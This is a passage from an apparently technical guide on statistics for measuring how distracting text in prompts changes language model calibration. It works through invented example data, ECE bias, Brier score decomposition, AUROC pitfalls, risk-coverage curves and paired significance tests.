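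More bins reduce cancellation, but they also leave fewer answers in each bin. Even a perfectly calibrated model might be right on 70% or 80% of a small group of answers at 0.75 confidence. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so chance differences in either direction raise the measured ECE.

We can calculate by how much. If a model has a probability *p* of being right on each of *n* answers in a bin, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Under the usual bell-curve approximation, the average distance from *p*, ignoring direction, is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times that. For a perfectly calibrated model with the clean version's mix of confidence levels, this gives:

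| Confidence | Share of answers | Expected gap with 1,000 items | Added to ECE | Expected gap with 100 items | Added to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.008 | 0.0039 | 0.025 | 0.0123 |
| 0.75 | 30% | 0.020 | 0.0060 | 0.063 | 0.0189 |
| 0.55 | 20% | 0.028 | 0.0056 | 0.089 | 0.0178 |
| Total | | | about 0.015 | | about 0.049 |

So an ECE of 0.05 on 100 questions is no evidence that this model is miscalibrated. The invented clean data has an ECE of exactly zero, which would be extremely unlikely in a real experiment.

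One might hope that this bias would cancel when we subtract the clean ECE from the distractor ECE, but it usually doesn't. Chance adds most to the ECE when the true gaps are near zero. When the true gaps are large, chance makes them larger about as often as it makes them smaller, so the effects nearly cancel. If the true accuracies at each confidence level were those in the invented data, the average measurements would be roughly:

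| Items | Clean ECE | Distractor ECE | Measured rise | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.109 | 0.060 | 0.100 |

With 100 questions, the measured harm averages about 60% of the true harm. So a bias that makes each version look worse calibrated can make the distractor look less harmful than it is.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the bias in real language model data. It repeatedly drew random subsets from 771 test sentences and calculated the ECE of each. The average ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500. The bias is fairly small, as we would expect when the ECE is this high. The standard deviation also fell, from 0.038 to 0.008, but 0.008 understates how much the ECE would vary across new samples of 500, because subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 sentences overlap heavily.

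*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which a test with fewer than 500 answers could reliably detect miscalibration only if it exceeded 10 percentage points. Detecting miscalibration of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers. The simulations used a squared version of ECE and evenly spread confidence scores, so these figures are only a rough guide for models that mostly report 90 or 95 percent confidence.

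### Correcting the bias

Meteorologists devised a correction for the squared calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin instead of taking its size. From each squared gap, it subtracts an estimate of what chance contributes:

corrected squared gap = (confidence − accuracy)² − accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (*n* − 1)

Averaging these over the bins, weighted by their size, gives the corrected error. Kumar and colleagues show that this estimate needs fewer answers than the uncorrected one to reach the same precision. In the invented distractor data, the correction lowers the squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0094. In the clean data, the corrected error is −0.0005 because the accuracies match the confidence levels more closely than chance would normally allow. A negative value is fine in an average over many experiments but awkward to report for a single one. The corrected error also can't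 be compared directly with ordinary ECEs from other papers, because it measures squared gaps.

Kumar and colleagues also propose a correction for ordinary ECE. It simulates new accuracies around the measured ones and subtracts the average amount by which the added noise raises the ECE. They describe this as a heuristic, and it works least well for a perfectly calibrated model. The measured accuracies already contain noise, and the simulation adds an equal, independent amount. Doubling the sources of noise multiplies its typical size by √2, so the average simulated ECE is about 1.41 times the measured one. The correction therefore removes only about 41% of the bias. With 100 items in the example above, the average clean ECE would fall from 0.049 to about 0.029, when the true value is zero.

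Another option is to set the number of bins from the data. Roelofs and colleagues use equal-count bins and keep adding more until accuracy no longer rises steadily with confidence. They call this method ECE-sweep, and *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration measurements. In tests based on image classifiers, ECE-sweep had less bias than the meteorologists' correction when the models were realistically miscalibrated, but more when they were perfectly calibrated.

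ECE-sweep suits distractor studies less well. It assumes that a more confident answer is at least as likely to be right, and a distractor could break that pattern. In the invented distractor data, accuracy is 65% at 0.55 confidence and 66% at 0.75, so a little noise would often reverse the order and stop the sweep early. The method could also choose a different number of bins for each version. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives a number of bins that limits the bias for a given sample size, so both versions can use the same number.

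With any of these methods, a researcher can estimate how much ECE chance alone would produce. The researcher keeps the model's actual confidence scores, simulates right and wrong answers as if every score were accurate, and averages the ECE over many simulations. For the invented data, this average is about 0.015 in the clean version and 0.014 in the distractor version, far below the distractor version's measured ECE of 0.100. Bootstrap intervals, which a later section covers, show how much an estimate varies but don't remove its bias.

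### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score needs no bins, and a lower score is better. With an outcome of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A right answer at 0.95 confidence adds only 0.05², or 0.0025, to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The totals for the invented data are:

| Confidence | Clean: right + wrong | Distractor: right + wrong |
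|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.19 + 22.56 | 1.38 + 90.25 |
| 0.75 | 14.06 + 42.19 | 10.31 + 47.81 |
| 0.55 | 22.28 + 27.23 | 13.16 + 10.59 |
| Total | 129.5 | 173.5 |
| Brier score (total / 1,000) | 0.1295 | 0.1735 |

The 100 confident errors account for more than half of the distractor total. The score also rises when the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. If its confidence goes from 0.55 to 0.95, the squared error triples from 0.30 to 0.90.

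Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model can get an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, as Model A did in the first section. If the model in the invented clean data did this, its ECE would stay at zero, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.1295 to 0.1539.

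However, the Brier score also depends on things other than calibration. A perfectly calibrated model whose accuracy and confidence both fall from 80% to 70% gets a worse score, 0.21 instead of 0.16. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that proper scoring rules in general don't measure calibration directly. The same objection applies to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which is presented as a calibration benchmark and uses the Brier score to evaluate 15 models. A model can score well there partly by getting more answers right.

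Splitting the score into parts largely solves this. Kumar and colleagues note that it equals the squared calibration error plus a term for how well confidence sorts the answers. That term can be divided again, into one part that depends only on overall accuracy and another that depends on how much accuracy varies between confidence levels:

| Part of the Brier score | Clean | Distractor | Change |
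|---|---|---|---|
| Squared calibration error | 0 | 0.0100 | +0.0100 |
| Accuracy × (1 − accuracy) | 0.1539 | 0.1716 | +0.0177 |
| Minus the variance of accuracy between levels | −0.0244 | −0.0081 | +0.0163 |
| Brier score | 0.1295 | 0.1735 | +0.0440 |

Less than a quarter of the rise comes from worse calibration, so correcting it perfectly would leave more than three-quarters of the rise. That remainder comes from lower accuracy and from smaller differences in accuracy between confidence levels.

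The Brier score also suits a paired design because each answer has its own squared error. For each question, the researcher can subtract the error on the clean prompt from the error on the prompt with the distractor, then average the differences. ECE does not allow this because it is defined only for a group of answers. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also has no upward bias in small samples.

### Testing a correction on distractor prompts

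Many systems pass a model's raw confidence through a calibration map, a function that converts each score into a corrected one. A common type, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of the score by a fixed number called the temperature. For example, a temperature of 1.5 changes a confidence of 0.95 to 0.88. Developers choose the temperature using questions with known answers, usually in prompts without irrelevant context.

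Such a map relies on future prompts resembling the ones used to fit it, an assumption Guo, Pleiss and colleagues state for the methods they review. Irrelevant text could break this assumption, so the researcher should fit the map on clean questions and apply it unchanged to both versions of a separate set of questions. Refitting it on distractor prompts would show how well a map could work if the system knew which prompts contained irrelevant text, but it normally doesn't.

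The invented data show the difficulty. These maps replace each confidence level with the accuracy measured at that level:

| Answers used to fit the map | ECE on clean version | ECE on distractor version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0.100 |
| Distractor | 0.099 | 0 |
| Equal mix of both | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The map fitted on clean answers changes nothing, since those answers were already calibrated. The map fitted on distractor answers corrects those answers but makes the clean ones miscalibrated. The mixed map is more misleading, because its ECE on the mix is zero even though it makes the model underconfident on most clean prompts and overconfident on most distractor prompts. These errors cancel when we combine the two. A team that tested only on mixed traffic would conclude that the map worked. The ECEs of zero also understate the error to expect on new questions, because these maps were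 fitted and tested on the same answers. In a real test, both versions of a question should go in the same set, either fitting or test, so that the map isn't tested on questions used to fit it.

Temperature scaling couldn't fully correct the model's scores on the distractor version, even if the developers fitted the temperature on that version. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. This helps at 0.95, where the model is overconfident, but it also lowers the scores at 0.55, which are already too low.

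Most of the evidence that calibration maps can fail when the input changes comes from image classifiers. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) found that networks remained overconfident on altered images even after recalibration. According to *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023), this happens because the best map for the original data is no longer the best one for the new data. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), maps worked well on ordinary and slightly corrupted images but sometimes worsened calibration on severely corrupted ones.

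There is less evidence for language models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) says that a temperature fitted on one dataset generalises poorly to others, but it cites earlier work for this. A calibration map might still work better after an irrelevant sentence is added than on a new dataset, because the questions stay the same. Applying an unchanged map to paired items would test this directly.

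## Measuring whether confidence still separates right from wrong answers

Temperature scaling and similar calibration maps change confidence scores but keep them in the same order, so they can help a model that is too confident in everything, but not one that has become as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Error-detection AUROC measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

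### Comparing every right answer with every wrong one

To calculate AUROC, a researcher compares each right answer with each wrong answer from the same version. A comparison scores 1 if the right answer has higher confidence, 0.5 if the two are tied, and 0 if the wrong answer has higher confidence. AUROC is the average score:

AUROC = (comparisons where the right answer is higher + half the ties) / (right answers × wrong answers)

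The clean version of the invented data has 810 right answers and 190 wrong ones, which makes 153,900 comparisons. Each of the 475 right answers at 0.95 has higher confidence than 165 wrong answers, and each of the 225 right answers at 0.75 has higher confidence than 90. That gives 78,375 + 20,250, or 98,625. Counting the rest in the same way gives:

| | Clean | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer has higher confidence | 98,625 | 71,775 |
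| Tie | 38,650 | 71,300 |
| Wrong answer has higher confidence | 16,625 | 28,525 |
| All comparisons | 153,900 | 171,600 |
| Total score, with ties as half | 117,950 | 107,425 |
| AUROC | 0.766 | 0.626 |

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a model that gives every answer the same confidence also gets 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives an example in which reversing the order of the scores turns an AUROC of 0.83 into 0.17.

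A value slightly below 0.5 may be noise, but a clear inversion is worse than having no confidence score, because most of the answers a filter withheld would be right. Reversing the scores would fix this only if the inversion were predictable. If scores were inverted only on prompts with distractors, reversing every score would make those on clean prompts misleading. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports that confidence based on agreement between repeated answers could invert for Gemini on audio questions, and recommends checking each type of input on a small labelled sample.

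Filtering out low-confidence answers can discard many right ones, even when AUROC is fairly high. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) found that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. The share withheld was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

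### A harmful change that AUROC misses

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't detect a change that keeps them in order. Suppose a distractor left every answer in the clean version of the invented data as it was, but changed the confidence levels:

| Old confidence | New confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 475 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 225 | 75 |
| 0.55 | 0.80 | 110 | 90 |

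Accuracy stays at 81% and AUROC at 0.766, because every comparison has the same result as before. But the 75 wrong answers in the middle row now have a confidence above 0.9, so the high-confidence error rate rises from 2.5% to 10.0%. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.121:

0.5 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.121

With the cut-off of 0.9, 800 orders would now ship unchecked, 100 of them wrong. Using the costs from the nursery example, the total cost would rise from $1,500 to $2,400, more than the $2,000 cost of checking every order.

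Moving the cut-off to 0.95 would bring the cost back to $1,500, because only the 500 answers at 0.99 would pass. Moving the cut-off can't fix the distractor version in the main invented data set. Its most confident answers are wrong 15.4% of the time, so every cut-off that lets any answers pass costs more than checking every order. The fall in AUROC from 0.766 to 0.626 is a sign of this problem. AUROC is useful mainly for telling a damaged ranking from a shifted scale.

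Real models also show shifts of this kind. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), reviewer models estimated whether a coding agent's patch would work. Telling them to look for problems lowered their estimates and improved calibration, but in one case the reviewer became more pessimistic about good and bad patches alike, and the AUROC barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.55.

*Beyond Belief* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested whether preliminary messages make models less susceptible to misinformation. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, several kinds of message, including unrelated ones, clearly shifted the model's general tendency to accept or reject claims, but its ability to tell true claims from false ones, measured by AUROC, changed by less than 0.005. These scores are for claims shown to the model and don't measure confidence in its own answers, but they suggest that unrelated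 text can shift scores without disturbing their ranking.

### Other reasons AUROC can change

A distractor can raise or lower the AUROC just by changing which answers are wrong. Suppose that, in the invented clean data, it turned 60 of the 110 right answers at 0.55 into wrong answers, left their confidence at 0.55, and changed nothing else. Accuracy would fall from 81% to 75%, but AUROC would rise from 0.766 to 0.847, even though the distractor only added errors and the 25 errors at 0.95 remained. AUROC would rise because the new errors all have low confidence, so they are easy to detect and improve the average.

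Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe this problem for image classifiers, where a method that lowers accuracy can raise AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that these AUROCs can't be compared between models at all, because each model makes its own set of errors.

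*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) disputes the idea that AUROC simply rewards poor accuracy. Among 484 image classifiers, the correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC was fourth in accuracy. This is good evidence against a general bias across models, but AUROC could still be biased in a particular paired test, where a distractor may add mostly easy errors or mostly hard ones.

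Pairing makes it possible to compare AUROC between versions using only the questions whose correctness did not change. In the invented data, these are the 740 questions answered right in both versions and the 150 answered wrong in both. Any difference in AUROC then comes from the confidence scores. This check can only supplement the main result, because it leaves out the 110 questions whose correctness changed, including the 50 right answers that became high-confidence errors.

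Ties also affect AUROC, because each one pulls it towards 0.5. In the invented data, the share of tied comparisons rises from 25% in the clean version to 42% with the distractor. If the model had written 95 wherever it wrote 75 in the clean version, AUROC would have fallen from 0.766 to 0.669, even though no right answer would have dropped below a wrong one in confidence.

The rule for ties therefore has to be the same in both versions, and a paper should state it. The formula printed in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives ties no credit. On the invented data, it would give 0.641 and 0.418, so wrong answers in the distractor version would seem to tend to get higher confidence than right ones.

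Ties are common in practice. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values on a set of film-review sentences, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences. They broke most of the ties by weighting each digit of the stated confidence by the probability the model gave it. Over four datasets, this raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so ties apparently weren't the main reason it was low.

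AUROC is also unstable when a model makes few errors. If a model gets 98 of 100 clean questions right, each of its two errors determines half of the AUROC, so moving one from the lowest confidence to the highest would lower the AUROC by 0.5. With no errors, AUROC is undefined. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which estimates whether a security filter's decisions are correct, avoids the undefined case by averaging AUROC only over test sets that contain both correct and incorrect decisions. In a distractor study, that rule could drop a test set from the clean average but keep it in the distractor average, so researchers should use only test sets with errors in both versions.

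### Why pooling the versions gives a different result

A researcher could also put the answers from both versions together and calculate one AUROC. That adds comparisons between right answers from one version and wrong answers from the other. In the invented data, these make up half of the total:

| Right answers from | Wrong answers from | Comparisons | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 153,900 | 0.766 |
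| Distractor | Distractor | 171,600 | 0.626 |
| Clean | Distractor | 178,200 | 0.562 |
| Distractor | Clean | 148,200 | 0.820 |
| Both | Both | 651,900 | 0.686 |

The pooled value, 0.686, is the average of the other four, weighted by the number of comparisons in each. It depends on how many prompts of each version the researcher includes, and it can't show whether the distractor made the ranking worse.

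Pooling can make a useless score look good. Suppose a model is right on 95% of clean questions and 50% of those with a distractor, and it gives every clean answer a confidence of 0.9 and every distractor answer 0.6. Within each version, all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. The pooled AUROC is 0.78, because the scores are lower on prompts with a distractor, and those prompts have more errors.

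The same effect can be much larger when researchers pool different tasks or questions. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested a predictor that knew how hard each task was but nothing about the attempt it was judging. Its AUROC was exactly 0.5 within each task but 0.945 when the tasks were pooled. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) scored repeated attempts at reasoning questions. One measure of confidence had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 when right answers were compared with wrong answers to the same question. On average, 99% of the pooled comparisons were between different questions.

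Pooling question sets can also reverse a ranking of methods. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compared 35 confidence methods on a language model's answers to four sets of questions. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method was better on every set but worse on some mixture of the sets.

The two separate AUROCs are the right comparison for measuring the effect of a distractor, but the pooled AUROC is more relevant for predicting how a system will handle mixed prompts, provided that the mix matches the one the system will receive. A deployed system that applies one confidence cut-off to all its prompts in effect ranks answers to clean and cluttered prompts together. In the invented data, a right answer to a clean prompt often has no higher confidence than a wrong answer to a cluttered one, as the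 0.562 in the table shows.

### From a ranking to a decision

AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, including many that nobody would use. At a cut-off of 0.9, the model in the invented data answers 50% of clean questions and gets 5.0% of those answers wrong, while it answers 65% of distractor questions and gets 15.4% of those wrong.

Risk-coverage curves compare the versions at every level of coverage. Each curve plots the error rate among answered questions, called the selective risk, against coverage. Lowering the confidence cut-off means the model answers more questions, which corresponds to moving right along the curve. A useful confidence score keeps the left side of the curve low.

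The invented data have only three confidence levels, so the clean version can reach coverages of only 50%, 80% and 100%, and the distractor version 65%, 90% and 100%. Apart from answering everything, they have no coverage in common. One solution is to admit tied answers in random order and calculate the expected error rate, as *ShiftGuard* (2026) does for image classifiers. This gives:

| Coverage | Clean error rate | Distractor error rate | Difference in points |
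|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0% | 15.4% | 10.4 |
| 65% | 9.6% | 15.4% | 5.8 |
| 80% | 12.5% | 18.9% | 6.4 |
| 90% | 16.1% | 20.6% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 19.0% | 22.0% | 3.0 |

At full coverage, the difference equals the 3-point loss of accuracy. At 50% coverage, it is more than three times as large, so the distractor lowers accuracy most among the answers a cautious user would rely on.

A single cut-off can't separate answers with the same confidence score, so Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend drawing the curve in steps, which shows only the results that a cut-off can produce. With Qwen3-32B, one cut-off withheld 23.6% of the film-review answers and gave 97.9% accuracy. The next available cut-off raised accuracy above 98% but withheld 39.7% of the answers. Drawing straight lines between the points instead of steps moved one of the five methods they compared from last place to first.

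Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so the relabelled scores, which keep that order, produce exactly the clean curve. Marking the 0.9 cut-off on each curve shows the change, because the mark moves from 50% coverage to 80%.

Some researchers summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. Jaeger and colleagues recommend this area because it reflects both accuracy and ranking. In the invented data, the area nearly doubles, from 0.085 to 0.167. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that the area gives too much weight to the most confident errors, because they are counted again at every level of coverage and raise the error rate most when few answers have been admitted.

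Traub and colleagues propose replacing the selective risk with the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly above the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.9, this is the high-confidence error rate. Its average over all levels of coverage follows from accuracy and AUROC:

average = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + (error rate)² / 2

For the invented data, it rises from 0.054 to 0.088. With accuracy held at 81%, the change in AUROC alone would have raised it to 0.076. The poorer ranking therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase, and the loss of accuracy for the rest.

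### A study of misleading evidence

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, measured accuracy, AUROC, ECE and the benefit of withholding answers on the same questions with different text in the prompt. They used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web document that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered each question under five conditions. Confidence was the probability of the chosen answer, normalised over "yes" and "no". These are the averages for the six models:

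| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% | 0.654 | 0.168 |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% | 0.477 | 0.456 |

When the incorrect document replaced the correct one, mean AUROC fell from 0.813 to 0.477 and mean ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.456. AUROC fell for every model, to between 0.420 and 0.542, so confidence was almost useless for finding errors.

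The incorrect documents were misleading, not irrelevant, so the size of this effect does not carry over to irrelevant text. The prompt also instructed the models to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that repeated a document's false claim was following instructions. This may explain why AUROC fell slightly below 0.5 on average, since models could be more confident when they followed the document than when they correctly contradicted it.

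The comparison also replaces a helpful document with a harmful one, which makes the change larger than if the incorrect document had been added to a prompt with no documents. In that case, AUROC fell from 0.665 without documents to 0.477 with the incorrect one. This still isn't a strict paired test, because the prompt without documents told the models to use their own knowledge. One model, Qwen3-8B, had an AUROC of only 0.458 without any document, although it got 85.5% of the questions right.

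The two conditions with both documents are better matched because they contain the same text in a different order. Putting the incorrect document first lowered mean AUROC by 0.10 and mean accuracy by 11.1 points. An effect this large is a good reason to keep a distractor in the same position in every condition.

Han and colleagues then used a fifth of the questions to test whether withholding low-confidence answers would improve the accuracy of the rest. With only the incorrect document, withholding lowered mean accuracy by 1.2 points at a target coverage of 75%, 0.9 points at 50% and 2.1 points at 25%. This lack of improvement is what one would expect from an AUROC near 0.5. When the correct document followed the incorrect one, withholding raised accuracy by 5.9, 7.6 and 9.7 points at the same coverage levels.

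Actual coverage was often higher than the target. When given only the incorrect document, Qwen3-4B answered 78.3% of the questions at all three targets, probably because that many answers were tied at the highest confidence. On average, the models answered 38.5% of the questions when the target was 25%. A table listing only the targets would not have shown these differences.

Adding a separate error detector helped much more. The detector used the model's confidence and the content of the question and document. Combining its output with confidence raised mean accuracy at the 25% target from 39.2% to 72.6%. The model also answered fewer questions with the combined score, 22.1% instead of 38.5%, but this probably explains little of the gain, because accuracy with confidence alone was about 40% at every target. However, Han and colleagues had trained the detector on labelled errors from prompts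 with only incorrect documents. When they trained it instead to recognise large drops in confidence relative to the correct document, it was slightly worse than chance at finding errors with only the incorrect document (AUROC 0.460).

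## Telling a real change from sampling noise

If a researcher repeated the experiment behind the invented data, accuracy might fall by 2 points or 5 points instead of 3. The result would vary because the researcher would pick different questions and because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. A 95% interval, which allows for both, is a range calculated by a method that captures the true change in about 95 of every 100 such experiments.

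### Keeping the pairs together

To find the interval for the accuracy drop, the researcher gives each question a score of 1 if the answer went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. In the invented data, 70 questions score 1, 40 score −1 and 890 score 0. The average is 0.03, which is the 3-point drop. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average:

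variance = (70 + 40) / 1,000 − 0.03² = 0.1091

The standard error, which is roughly how far the measured average typically is from the true one, is √(0.1091 / 1,000), or 0.0104. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured average, so it runs from about 1.0 to 5.0 points.

Now suppose the researcher loses track of which answers belong together and treats the two versions as separate samples. The variance of a right-or-wrong score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), and the variances of the two versions add up:

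standard error = √((0.81 × 0.19 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 1,000) = 0.0180

The interval becomes −0.5 to 6.5 points. It includes zero, so the same 2,000 answers no longer show that the distractor did any harm.

Pairing helps because it removes the difficulty that both versions of a question share. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the gain depends on how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. The same calculation for high-confidence errors, with 85 new ones and 10 removed, gives a smaller gain:

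| Change in the invented data | Estimate in points | Paired interval | Interval as separate samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −0.5 to 6.5 |
| Rise in high-confidence errors | 7.5 | 5.6 to 9.4 | 5.4 to 9.6 |

Only 15 questions had a high-confidence error in both versions, so there was little shared difficulty to remove. The rise is large enough to be clear whether or not it is removed.

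### McNemar's test

McNemar's test asks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. If the distractor had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 110 tosses we would expect 55 heads, with a standard deviation of √110 / 2, or 5.2. The 70 flips from right to wrong are 15 above that, or 2.9 standard deviations. The usual formula gives the same result:

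z = (70 − 40) / √(70 + 40) = 2.9

Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, about 0.4% of the time (p = 0.004). For high-confidence errors, z is (85 − 10) / √95, or 7.7, far larger than chance could plausibly produce.

The formula leaves out the 890 questions that were right in both versions or wrong in both, but its result depends heavily on the total number of flips. If the same 3-point drop had come from 410 flips, the most these accuracies allow, z would be only 1.5 (p = 0.14), and the interval would run from −1.0 to 7.0 points. Wang shows that this coin-toss reasoning, the paired standard error and the bootstrap described below give nearly the same answer for right-or-wrong scores.

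High-confidence errors can be rare, and the formula is unreliable for small counts. With five new errors and none removed, it gives p = 0.03, but the correct value is 0.06, because five coin tosses all land the same way 1 time in 16. Researchers should use the exact coin-toss probabilities when counts are small.

### Comparing clean prompts with themselves

McNemar's test only detects an imbalance between the two directions of change. If a distractor turned 200 right answers wrong and 200 wrong answers right, z would be zero, although the distractor might have disrupted the model badly. To judge the total number of flips, the researcher needs to know how many would have happened without the distractor.

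If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the chance that it is right in exactly one of two runs is 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 9.5% when *p* is 95% and 50% when *p* is 50%. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for paired comparisons, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures this noise with a "null test", which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The study concerns changes in behaviour after further training, but the test suits distractors equally well. The researcher runs the clean version twice and compares the runs exactly as they would compare the clean and distractor versions. Suppose this gave the following results, with the second clean run invented like the rest of the data:

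| Change from the first clean run | Second clean run | Distractor version |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 45 | 70 |
| Wrong to right | 43 | 40 |
| All flips | 88 | 110 |
| New high-confidence errors | 12 | 85 |
| Removed high-confidence errors | 11 | 10 |

With the distractor, 110 answers flipped, but 88 flipped in a clean rerun without it, so the distractor did not cause all 110 flips. McNemar's test can check whether the difference of 22 is also noise. If 50 questions flipped in both comparisons, 60 flipped only with the distractor and 38 only in the clean rerun. That gives a z of 22 / √98, or 2.2 (p = 0.03), which is some evidence that the distractor caused extra flips. The evidence on high-confidence errors is much stronger, with 85 new ones against a baseline of 12.

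The 3-point accuracy drop needs no such subtraction, because flips caused by noise tend to cancel out. In the clean rerun, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. If it had fallen by 3 points too, the researcher would have had reason to suspect that something else changed between the runs, such as the provider's version of the model.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Running each version of a question many times gives a better estimate of how much the distractor changed the model's accuracy, but noise still inflates any measure that ignores the direction of the change. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly with or without the distractor, and answers each version 20 times, the two shares of correct answers will still differ by about 13 percentage points on average.

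This affects both of the measures that Zhang and colleagues used for meaningless text: instability, the average size of the change per question, and worst-tail degradation, the average loss among the worst-affected tenth of questions. They estimated the contribution of noise, or noise floor, from the answers to clean prompts alone:

1. For each question, draw 20 answers at random from the 20 clean ones, allowing repeats, to serve as a mock clean version.
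2. Draw ten pairs of answers from the same 20 to stand in for the answers with each of the ten random texts.
3. Calculate both measures as if these were real data.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and average the results.
5. Subtract these averages from the values measured in the real experiment.

Sampling noise can account for most of the measured effect. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, 5.3 of the 6.6 points of measured instability were noise.

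Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a correction for the noise floor, not an unbiased estimate of the effect. The correction probably removes too much, because it is calculated as if the true change were zero for every question, which is when noise most inflates the apparent size of a change.

Worst-tail degradation has another problem, similar to the selection trap. The questions that seem to have lost the most include some that were merely unlucky in the runs with added text. To check for this, the researchers randomly split the runs of each version in half. They used one half to choose the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss on them, then swapped the halves and averaged the results over 200 random splits. Bad luck in the half used to choose the questions doesn't carry over to the other half, so it can't inflate the measured loss.

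The table compares the methods for gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5, in percentage points:

| Model and benchmark | Measured loss in worst tenth | Noise floor | After subtraction | Split-sample estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 (19.9 to 38.1) |
| gpt-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 (5.8 to 18.4) |
| gpt-5.4, SimpleQA | 22.0 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 10.7 (5.5 to 16.6) |

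The split-sample estimate was higher than the subtracted one in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, as would be expected if subtraction removes too much. The split-sample estimate may also be too low for the questions with the largest true losses, because half the runs are not enough to identify all of them. Both methods indicate that the losses are real but smaller than the unadjusted figures.

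A researcher looking for the questions or distractors that cause the most high-confidence errors can use the same split, selecting them from the first half of the runs and then measuring how often they cause such errors in the second half.

### Bootstrapping changes in ECE and AUROC

The paired formula also works for the Brier score and the overconfidence gap, but not for ECE and AUROC, which give no score for each question. The paired bootstrap gets around this by treating the questions in the experiment as a stand-in for all the questions the researcher could have asked:

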